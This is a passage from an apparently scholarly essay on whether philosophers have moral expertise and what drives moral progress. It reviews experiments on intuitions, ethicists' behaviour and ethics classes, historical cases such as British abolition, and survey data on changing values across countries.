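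Over all five stories, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. In the shark story, the wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. The shark result would also no longer be significant after a correction for testing several stories, although the framing effect on philosophers in a version of the disease problem would be.

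Horvath (2022) reviews the other comparisons between philosophers and laypeople in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*. Guido Löhr asked both groups about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you a life of perfect but illusory happiness. Philosophers answered different versions of the question somewhat more consistently than laypeople, although 29 percent of the philosophers contradicted themselves. In another experiment, adding four intermediate options to a trolley case changed how ethicists judged the original two, but had no significant effect on laypeople.

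Some early evidence against philosophers' judgment was unreliable. One team reported in 2013 that philosophers' moral judgments depended on whether a story was about "you" or someone else, and that the smell of disinfectant influenced those judgments. A much larger test by Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect of perspective in philosophers or non-philosophers, and other researchers have had little success replicating studies like the one on smell.

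### What philosophers may be experts in

Horvath distinguishes two kinds of expertise that could justify trusting philosophers' intuitive verdicts on cases. Philosophers might have mastery, like strong chess players, and judge cases far better than laypeople. Or they might have only immunity, meaning that they share most people's understanding of concepts such as knowledge but resist distractions better.

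Mastery should produce large differences between experts and others. In chess, an international master loses to an average club player in fewer than one game in a hundred. But in a study of how names refer to people, 84 percent of philosophers of language and 77 percent of laypeople gave the answer that most philosophers expect, not a significant difference. Chess players also learn from thousands of positions with quick, reliable feedback on their mistakes, whereas a philosophy student who misjudges a thought experiment may never find out. Horvath concludes that philosophers probably have neither kind of expertise to the degree that this defense of their intuitions requires.

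*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training contributes to it. More of them credit philosophers with an advantage in analyzing moral problems than with an advantage in judging them.

Comparisons between professionals and laypeople can't show what training does, because people with certain intuitions may be more likely to study philosophy, or to stay in it. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel of the University of Warsaw therefore followed philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) reports that they tested three versions of the idea that training improves judgments about cases, and found their results compatible with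 the weakest version at best. In July 2026 Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a new experiment on this question, according to Bauer's *Survey* (2026).

There is better evidence that philosophers are good at reasoning. They outperform comparison groups on short math problems with tempting wrong answers, and in a 1991 study philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than groups that included schoolteachers. This skill would be enough if Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen are right that philosophers don't rest their verdicts on intuition. They point out that Gettier argued that his character lacked knowledge because the belief was true by coincidence.

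Horvath finds this convincing as an account of what philosophers write. It is less clear that the arguments persuade people. In an experiment with a stopped-clock story, neither an argument that the person in the story had knowledge nor an argument that they lacked it significantly affected participants' verdicts. If arguments generally have so little effect, philosophers may be adding them to verdicts they would have reached anyway. But this was one experiment with two arguments, and participants answering a questionnaire have little reason to think hard about either.

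Individually biased philosophers could still form a reliable community. If half of them first learned about the trolley problem through Switch and half through Push, the influence of order would partly cancel out across the profession, and each group could challenge the other's verdicts. But if nearly everyone starts with Switch, they will share the bias, and their agreement will make it harder to notice. Michael Otsuka has suggested that something like this happened with later variants of the problem, in which the side track loops back. When he taught undergraduates the cases in an unusual order, most of those who gave an opinion rejected a verdict that moral philosophers widely share. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

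### How ethicists behave

Someone could judge hypothetical cases badly and still live well, so Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied how ethicists behave. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reviews 18 measures that compare ethicists with other philosophers and, in some cases, with professors in other fields. The table gives several.

| Behavior | Source | Ethicists, percent | Other philosophers, percent | Other professors, percent |
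|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered emails that seemed to come from students | observed | 62 | 59 | 58 |
| Paid the registration fee for a conference | records | 74 | 76 | – |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | self-report | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Gave at least 3 percent of their income to charity | self-report | 66 | 42 | 63 |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | self-report | 13 | 14 | 10 |
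| Registered as an organ donor | self-report | 68 | 65 | 69 |

State records showed that all three groups voted at the same rate. At conferences, people in ethics sessions talked during presentations and left trash behind as much as people in other philosophy sessions did. The ethicists did worse on one indirect measure. Among fairly obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf in leading academic libraries, 8.5 percent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the others.

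The self-reports warrant particular caution. BioEdge notes that professors who claimed to answer at least 98 percent of student emails answered an average of 64 percent of those the researchers sent. Ethicists also said they gave more to charity than other philosophers did, but when the researchers promised a $10 donation for each completed survey, the offer raised the other philosophers' response rate from 59 to 67 percent and left the ethicists' rate at 59 percent.

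Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures and counted behavior that broke a common moral norm in 20.8 percent of observations of ethicists and 21.1 percent of observations of other philosophers. That difference is uncertain by only about a percentage point either way, although the measures are mixed and some of the norms are disputed. Schwitzgebel and Rust chose things that are easy to count, so they can't say whether ethicists are gentler with their children or more likely to resist a false ideology. In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner reported similarly little difference in a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

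Ethicists do hold stricter opinions. In the American survey, 60 percent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of other professors. But the link between people's opinions and their conduct was about equally weak in all three groups. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as challenging the idea that explicit reasoning does much to change how people act. The comparison is not an experiment, however. If people who find it hard to behave well are more likely to take up ethics, studying it might improve their behavior and still leave them no better than their colleagues.

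### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Random assignment avoids this problem because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used it in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, which they describe as the first controlled study of how ordinary philosophy classes affect real choices. They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

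The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had studied charity. In the meat group, 43 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* adds that students showed no sign of returning to old habits during the two months of data.

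A drop of about one meat purchase in seven is a large effect for a single class. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown factor. She added that another nudge might undo it. The receipts also cover only campus purchases, so students may have eaten more meat elsewhere.

Schwitzgebel and his coauthors disagreed about the cause. He suspected that social influence had the largest effect, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarians, followed by the video and then the argument. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part. The three tested the video's effect in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). In three more classes, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by James Rachels,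 and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms.

Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers obtained. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the video made no difference to this increase. So the video was probably not the main cause of the change in opinion, but the effect of the argument is still hard to separate from the social influence of the discussion. The design was also weaker because every class studied meat, so something else that changed during the term could have contributed to the decline in meat purchases.

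Facts can have a similar effect without a philosophical argument. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk on how eating meat affects the climate and health, and reported that the students were still eating less meat three years later.

The studies suggest that teaching can speed up the spread of a moral view, at least for a while and among students who have chosen to take a philosophy class. None of this research is evidence that philosophers are making new moral discoveries any faster, because the classes passed on arguments against eating meat that Singer and Rachels had been publishing since the 1970s.

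### Arguments for giving to charity

Researchers can test a written argument without teachers or classmates. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, used a version of Singer's argument that if you should make a small sacrifice to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give money to save children far away. They added that distance seems to matter because our feelings evolved when people could help only those nearby, so our weaker response to distant suffering may be no guide to its importance.

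In this preregistered experiment, the argument raised donations, and so did an emotional appeal with a picture of a single child in need. The difference between the two was not significant. That doesn't prove they were equally effective, but the result is surprising if feelings rather than arguments move people to give, as many psychologists and charities believe. Lindauer and colleagues had also predicted that the argument and the picture together would work better than either alone, but found no support for this.

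Schwitzgebel had found in earlier experiments that other philosophical arguments did not raise donations, so he and Cushman held a contest for one that would. Participants had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for those who read an unrelated text. This shows that a good argument can raise donations, but because the winner was chosen from many entries, it doesn't show that arguments usually do. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still describe the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

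Even a large effect would not be evidence that the argument is correct. The picture of a child also raised donations, though it gave people no new reason to think they had a duty to donate. A skilled writer might also persuade people to give less. A better test of reasoning would compare a sound argument with a clearly flawed one for the same conclusion. If both raised donations equally, readers would probably be responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning.

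## Historical cases of moral progress

Experiments can follow the effects of a moral argument for months, or at most a few years. The largest changes in moral practice took generations, so the evidence about them comes from historians. They have studied few cases as closely as Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 and of slavery in most of its colonies in 1833.

### How Britain abolished slavery

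Unease about slavery is very old. Aristotle felt the need to argue that some people are slaves by nature, and Roman and medieval lawyers held that slavery was contrary to nature but allowed by the customs of nations. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century people challenged only particular practices, and no movement tried to end slavery as such.

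Quakers were the first community to question slavery consistently. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their Quaker meeting a written protest based on the Golden Rule. The meeting took no action, but other dissenters kept raising the issue. They argued that slavery required violence, which Quakers rejected, and that it encouraged wealth and pride, which Quakers distrusted.

According to Brown, these dissenters survived because Quakers had no priests with the authority to silence them, and because Pennsylvania had slaves but did not depend on them. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slave-grown sugar, Quakers quickly shut down similar protests. Even in Pennsylvania, Quakers did not ban members from owning slaves until the 1760s and 1770s.

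Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, took the argument against slavery beyond the Quakers. He sent pamphlets throughout the American colonies and to England while the colonists were asserting their natural rights against Parliament. He and his allies asked why enslaved Africans did not have the same rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side proposed to free anyone. But by blaming each other, they made slavery look like something people had chosen, and opposing it became a way to show one's virtue.

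In 1787 a mostly Quaker group founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. Its supporters sent Parliament about a hundred petitions in 1788 and more than five hundred in 1792, when the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. The House of Lords did not agree, and war with revolutionary France then made any reform look dangerous. Parliament finally banned the trade in 1807. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* notes that William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that same year that slavery itself should continue for a while.

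Abolitionists founded a society in 1823 to work for the gradual end of slavery, and later demanded its immediate end. About a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833, and Parliament passed an abolition act that year. The act paid slaveowners £20 million in compensation and made most of the freed people work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

Enslaved people had resisted all along, by escaping and rebelling. In 1791 they rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and in 1804 they and their allies founded the independent state of Haiti. Tens of thousands joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The authorities executed more than 300 people, and news of the reprisals strengthened demand in Britain for abolition.

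### Argument, interest and pressure

The long delay before abolition is hard to explain if moral argument ended slavery. Natural rights had been a familiar idea for centuries, and Brown doubts that they would ever have led to abolition without a political use for them. Even being enslaved did not always turn people against slavery. Brown mentions a group of West African princes who traded slaves until other traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. They resumed trading slaves after they were returned home.

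Some philosophers still give reasoning a central role. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue that people who learn more about a despised group notice that they are treating similar cases differently, and correct the inconsistency. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that nobody has the evidence to show this. Researchers would need data that no one collected in the eighteenth century. They would have to establish that the same people who learned the facts also changed their moral views, that the learning came first, and that nothing else, such as rising wealth or social pressure, caused both. They would also have to show that reasoning, rather than sympathy or shame, connected the two.

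Rehren and Blunden apply this criticism only to the idea that reasoning directly changed many people's minds. Reasoning can also cause change indirectly, by persuading a few people whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity. The history of abolition fits this pattern fairly well. A few Quakers worked out why slavery conflicted with their principles, and their view reached most other people through a political quarrel and a mass campaign.

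The best-known economic explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because industrialization had made it less profitable. In 1977 Seymour Drescher showed that the slave economy was still very valuable when Parliament acted against it, and few historians now accept Williams's explanation in its original form.

Opposition to slavery was still strongly connected with industry. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. They used underground coal and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, neither of which abolitionists could have influenced, to predict where industry would grow. Places where industry grew for these reasons sent more petitions. On a surviving petition from Manchester,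 manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and signed earlier than people in other occupations.

Figueroa and Fouka also examined how members of Parliament voted in 1833. They could link only one manufacturer to slave ownership, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of those with noble titles. Yet the nobles were no more favorable to abolition than the merchants, which suggests that income from slavery was not all that mattered. In speeches on all subjects, nobles appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm less than other members did, and industrialists appealed to them more.

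The manufacturers had little to lose from abolition, but they do not seem to have expected to profit from it, since neither support for free trade nor an interest in textiles made a member of Parliament more likely to vote for it. Among prominent men of the time, only being a Quaker predicted membership of the 1787 society better than being a manufacturer. So industrialization seems to have helped by giving money and influence to people whose values already inclined them against slavery.

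The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson emphasizes the pressure that social movements put on the powerful. From her study of the American debate over slavery, she concludes that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to correct slaveowners' bias. Slaveowners accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God but denied that these ruled out slavery. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favor the abolitionists either, because many of them shared their opponents' racial and biblical assumptions. In her view, the powerful began to listen to reasons only when mass resistance, including by the enslaved, made it harder for them to get their way. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes her model of moral inquiry as including action as well as talk.

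This explains why good arguments can fail for so long, but Anderson's conclusion is too strong if she means that the victims of a wrong must always help end it. Animals and small children cannot organize, yet legislators have given both some protection. Resistance could also delay reform. In the 1790s, the uprising in Saint-Domingue helped British defenders of the slave trade because they could blame the violence on abolitionist ideas.

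### Whether abolition was inevitable

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral change depends on what people happen to do, and that slavery might still be legal and common today if people had acted differently. Brown thinks abolition was unlikely, given how profitable slavery was, though he accepts that nobody can prove this. Another argument, in 80,000 Hours' notes on the interview, is that if abolition had been inevitable, several societies should have independently produced lasting campaigns against slavery, but such a campaign arose only once.

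That is good evidence that abolition was unlikely in the ancient or medieval world, but weaker evidence about the modern one. Britain was the first country to industrialize and then used its navy and diplomacy to suppress the slave trade elsewhere, so we cannot tell whether other industrial societies would have turned against slavery without British influence.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for singling out the Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentioning Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue. It also says that he leaves out war and the payments to slaveowners. MacAskill does credit rebels in general terms. According to HistPhil (2023), he attributes the end of slavery to enslaved rebels and politicians as well as to thinkers and writers. HistPhil also says that most scholars of abolition at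 least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. The criticism still matters for anyone hoping to repeat the success of abolition, because a movement that needed a revolution and £20 million to pay slaveowners is much harder to copy than one that needed only a few unconventional moralists.

### Duelling and foot-binding

Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) examines practices, such as duelling, that people abandoned long after the arguments against them were well known. The Independent's *The Honour Code* explains that churches had long called duelling immoral, Enlightenment philosophers thought it irrational, and states all over Europe had made it illegal. Francis Bacon, then England's attorney general, spoke against it in court in 1614. Yet the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister, because a gentleman who ignored an insult lost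 the respect of other gentlemen.

Appiah argues that duelling ended when it stopped bringing honor, by which he means a right to respect. Once shopkeepers could duel and newspapers mocked the practice, fighting a duel no longer showed that a man was a gentleman. In 1844 the British army changed its rules so that officers could apologize without disgrace, and duelling soon died out. A review in International Socialism objects that duelling in Britain was already largely a charade before Wellington joined an anti-duelling society. On that view, the decline of duelling partly caused the change in the honor code.

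For almost a thousand years, Chinese families broke and bound their daughters' feet to keep them tiny. The scholar Che Ruoshui condemned the practice in the thirteenth century, and an imperial ban failed in the 1660s. Foot-binding then collapsed within about a generation around 1900. Appiah attributes this to concern for national honor, citing reformers such as Kang Youwei who told the emperor that foot-binding made China a laughingstock abroad.

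Honor also explains only part of why footbinding ended in China. A family that stopped binding on its own risked leaving its daughter without a husband. Reformers solved this by founding societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued, from interviews with elderly women, that binding also kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined as factory-made cloth replaced handmade cloth. None of these explanations requires people to have found a new argument that crippling girls was wrong.

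### Bentham and the law on homosexuality

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay in about 1785 against punishing sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. Louis Crompton, who edited the essay as *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham 1978), describes it as the earliest known argument for such a reform in England. Bentham looked for any harm that could justify the punishment and found none. He argued that sex between men did not weaken them or threaten marriage or the population, and he pointed to how common it had been in ancient Greece and Rome.

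Jeremy Bentham did not publish his 1785 essay on sex between men, or the further writings on the subject that he produced between 1814 and 1816. The Conversation's *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill* reports that someone who catalogued the later writings in the 1930s added the note "Would be prosecuted if published today". Parliament legalized private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967. Crompton's edition of the essay appeared eleven years later, so the essay can hardly have caused the reform.

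Other people reached similar conclusions without Bentham's essay. In 1957 an official British committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men, on the ground that private morality was not the law's business. France had gone much further in 1791, six years after Bentham wrote, when its revolutionary assembly left sodomy out of the new penal code. The argument was therefore available to reformers in both countries, so something else must explain the 176 years between the French reform and England's in 1967.

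### Theories of how morality improves

Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) argues that reasoning is the main cause of the expansion of moral concern. People defending their conduct to their group have to offer reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. Once they reason this way, they can see that their own group is only one among many, and that its interests do not matter more just because it is theirs. Singer thinks this leads people to extend concern from family and tribe to all of humanity, and then to animals. The history of abolition supports his claim that concern expands better than his claim that reasoning drives the expansion, since for centuries people were able to stop following the reasoning at a convenient point.

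Ending the punishment of homosexuality does not fit the expanding-circle theory well, because it did not admit a new kind of being to the circle. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, a July 2026 paper, Rafael Ruiz counts it among cases where people made progress by ceasing to treat an act as a moral matter. He also separates the circle's width, or who counts at all, from its depth, or how much they count. Few societies thought that women's interests counted for nothing, so women's emancipation mostly increased depth. Sometimes it is better to shrink the circle, for instance by giving less weight to sacred objects. Ruiz concludes that widening the circle is only one important form of progress. If the theory's defenders stretch it to cover every other form, it becomes another name for moral progress and no longer explains it.

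Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, also think there are several basic kinds of moral progress, but concentrate on the conditions that make inclusive morality possible. Humans evolved in small groups for whom strangers could bring violence and disease, so hostility to outsiders was often useful. On their theory, that hostility is a flexible response to signs of danger, and people who are safe, healthy and reasonably prosperous can be more inclusive at less risk. This helps explain why moves toward inclusion were rare before modern times, and why they can reverse when people feel threatened or when propagandists persuade them that they are. The theory fits Parliament's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 less well, because it came during a long war with France, when life expectancy in England was only about 40 years.

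Philip Kitcher, who measures moral progress by the problems it solves, has more recently asked what method of moral inquiry would work better than relying on luck. He proposes that people find moral problems by listening to complaints, and settle them through discussion that includes everyone affected, uses accurate information, and requires each participant to take the others' interests seriously. If British debates about sugar had followed this method, enslaved people would have taken part from the start. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress (2023)* uses Kitcher's theory to examine whether adopting a better method could itself be moral progress, as well as a means to it.

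A method alone probably cannot identify moral progress. We also have to decide whose complaints are legitimate, since slaveowners complained bitterly about losing their property. Rahel Jaeggi has recently defended another process-based theory, in which progress is a kind of learning that prevents regression. In his 2025 reply, Sauer argues that her reasons for avoiding any list of concrete improvements are inadequate, and that we can simply identify cases such as abolition as progress.

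### Judging the past by present standards

If people had come to approve of slavery rather than condemn it, they would presumably regard our condemnation as the error. This is a problem for any claim of moral progress that rests only on our agreement with the later view. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this circularity by judging how a change came about. If people changed their minds because they corrected a bias or learned from trying a new way of living, we have a reason to think the new view is better without assuming so from the start.

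Abolition provides some support of this kind. Slavery's strongest defenders often profited from it, and people generally distrust testimony from those who stand to gain, whatever the subject. Emancipation was also an experiment, and *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines what societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States expected to learn from it. In Jamaica, sugar output fell sharply after 1838 because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. Planters called this a failure, while the freed people thought that choosing their own work was the point of emancipation. What people learned from the results therefore depended on whether those who had been enslaved could help interpret them. Anderson's approach reduces the circularity without removing it, because we still have to decide whose experience counts as evidence.

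### Regress

Moral progress can be reversed. Slavery had largely disappeared from England by the thirteenth century, but English merchants and planters later built one of the largest slave systems in history. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. In 1885 Parliament made it easier to convict men for sex with each other, a century after Bentham wrote an essay against punishing it. Moral debate can also strengthen the wrong side. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how Protestants used to regard slavery as a tolerable evil. When some of them began to attack it, others defended it in ever more idealistic terms.

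Some wrongs have grown while others have shrunk. LSE's *Moral Progress* mentions factory farming as a caveat to the claim that the circle of moral concern has expanded, since the number of animals involved has risen. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, nonetheless considers the case for overall moral decline weak. There is no agreed way to weigh the end of legal slavery against billions of animals in factory farms, so the safest claims of progress are about one practice in one place, and they can be true even if much has got worse elsewhere.

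### Whether the trend is evidence for moral facts

Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) argues that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is correct and people have some ability to recognize this. Debunking skeptics say that our moral beliefs come from genes, culture and emotion, which would have influenced us in the same way whatever the moral facts were. Huemer answers that these influences cannot explain why values have become more liberal on so many issues. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, he lists war, slavery, women's suffrage, torture and colonization, among others, and says that the trend has lasted for millennia and affects virtually every country.

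Hopster argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that anti-realism explains the history better than realism does. An anti-realist can use Buchanan and Powell's theory. If safety and prosperity make outsiders less threatening, they should soften attitudes on many issues at once, which is the pattern Huemer says skeptics cannot explain. Powerful countries also spread their values through empire, trade and education. Someone who comes to care about equality in one area may also extend it to another for the sake of consistency, whether or not there are moral facts.

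Huemer could reply that prosperity merely removes obstacles to recognizing moral truth. To tell these explanations apart, we would need many societies that became rich and secure without influencing one another, and there are very few. The trend is also less steady than he suggests, since the Atlantic slave trade grew for most of three centuries. His argument therefore gives realists little extra support. Someone can doubt the argument and still believe in moral progress, as Sauer does. He explains modern moral improvement by cultural evolution and argues that realism cannot account for it.

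The changes could still be improvements even if, as some anti-realists argue, interests and circumstances explain the trend. Freed people were better off whatever motives the manufacturers of Manchester had. But such explanations cast doubt on the idea that societies changed because they had learned something, and therefore on any expectation that they will get the next moral question right.

### Finding an argument and getting people to accept it

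The table shows how long each reform took. The dates of the early arguments are somewhat arbitrary, since earlier statements may be lost or less explicit.

| Practice | Early argument | Organized campaign | Reform | Years from argument to reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1688 | 1787 | 1807 | 119 |
| Slavery in British colonies | 1688 | 1823 | 1833 | 145 |
| Duelling in Britain | 1614 | early 1840s | 1844 (army rules) | 230 |
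| Foot-binding in China | 1270s | 1874 | 1912 (national ban) | about 640 |
| Sex between men in England and Wales | about 1785 | 1958 | 1967 | about 180 |

In every case, far more time passed before a campaign began than the campaign then took to succeed. An earlier campaign might not have worked as quickly, because people tend to organize when success begins to look possible. A society against the slave trade in 1700 would have had no dispute over natural rights to draw on and few manufacturers to sign its petitions. Still, these were mostly delays in acceptance.

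This counts against the most direct case for paying philosophers to speed up moral progress. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Krister Bykvist, Toby Ord and MacAskill argue that false moral views helped make past atrocities possible, and that society invests astonishingly little in working out what morality requires. The post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* quotes this passage and questions whether moral philosophy has the effect they assume. A better argument against some present wrong might go unread for a century, as Bentham's did.

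Finding the argument may still have been a larger part of the problem than the table suggests. Las Casas and the Roman lawyers criticized slavery, but very few people before the eighteenth century concluded that it should end everywhere. The sample is also biased, because historians can measure a delay only when someone made the argument early and reform eventually followed. It leaves out causes that have had good arguments for centuries without achieving reform, which would make acceptance look even slower. It also leaves out wrongs that nobody has yet recognized, where the obstacle is finding the argument.

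## Measurements of moral change across countries and decades

Historians can date a reform to the year, but they can seldom tell how many people had changed their minds by then. For recent decades, opinion surveys provide partial evidence. The main source is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and whose eighth wave is scheduled for 2024 to 2026. In the first seven waves, researchers surveyed about 450,000 people in 105 countries, drawing a new representative sample of adults each time.

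Many of the questions ask whether something, such as divorce, abortion or homosexuality, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Others ask which qualities children should learn, or whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

The political scientist Christian Welzel combined twelve questions into an index of "emancipative values", meaning support for individual choice and equality. The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index* lists its four parts:

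- reproductive choice, measured by acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- gender equality in education, jobs and power
- people's voice, or the priority given to free speech and to having a say in public affairs and at work
- personal autonomy, measured by whether people want children to be independent and imaginative rather than obedient

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their average. Someone who scores 0.9 on gender equality, 0.7 on choice, 0.5 on voice and 0.3 on autonomy gets 0.6, the same as someone who scores 0.6 on everything. The average can hide changes in the parts, which don't always move together. Lui (2016) found a general global rise in equality and choice over the first six waves, but no steady trend in voice or autonomy.

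The index is also weaker evidence of a worldwide rise than it may seem. Welzel estimated its values for the decades before the surveys by working backwards from later data, as *Constructing Indices for Secular and Emancipative Values* explains. Among countries that were not fully free in 1995 and have at least fifteen years of survey data, the average score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Statistical tests suggest that the full index does not measure the same thing in every country, although scores for the part on reproductive choice can be compared.

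### Countries growing apart

In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether countries' values had become more alike. They used 40 questions asked in all seven waves of the World Values Survey, with data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question they calculated how much the national averages varied and whether that variation grew over time.

The spread between countries' answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first survey wave to the last, it increased by 141 percent for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

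These are the most extreme cases. Across all 40 questions, the median correlation between time and spread was a modest 0.28. Far fewer countries took part in the first wave than in later ones, so some of the increase may come from new countries joining. Jackson and Medvedev checked this by following 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries had more distinctive values in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the divergence seems real, but it has slowed, with no significant further change in the 2010s.

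Most of the divergence in values between countries came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Neighboring countries became more alike. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but wealth and distinctiveness were not significantly linked in Asia or Africa. This is hard to reconcile with theories that safety and prosperity make people more inclusive, unless something else about a society affects how it responds to wealth.

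Countries' values can also diverge while changing in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.30.

There is good evidence that such shared movement is common. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) used surveys from 94 societies since the 1980s to estimate how opinion had moved on 33 moral issues. They split the societies at random into two groups 300 times and compared the changes in each group. The correlation between the two groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, so opinion on each issue tended to move in similar ways in both. These are averages over many societies, and a single country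 can move the other way, as Pakistan did on obedience.

### Arguments that persuade both sides

In 2019, Pontus Strimling and his colleagues proposed an explanation for such trends. They started from the finding that liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while arguments about the other three persuade mostly conservatives. Later versions of the theory include liberty among the concerns that can persuade almost anyone.

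Same-sex marriage is a convenient example because the case for it appeals to fairness and the case against it to authority and purity, as Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* explains. Suppose a country has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and half of each group supports same-sex marriage. 100 liberal opponents then hear an argument for it, and 100 liberal supporters hear an argument against it. If 10 of the opponents change their minds but only 2 of the supporters do, there are 8 more liberal supporters. Among conservatives, the same number of arguments changes 10 minds each way. But supporters are now a majority in the country, so conservatives start to hear more arguments for same-sex marriage than against it, and their opinion shifts towards support too.

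In the mathematical version, *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favored opinion, and *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population. In each period, a person hears an argument with probability *d*, and an argument of a kind they accept converts them with probability *s*. The conservative share then grows by *dsq*(*l* − *c*), so conservatives follow liberals with a lag. If both groups start with the same share *p*, the liberal share at first grows by *dsap*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the favored opinion's "argument advantage".

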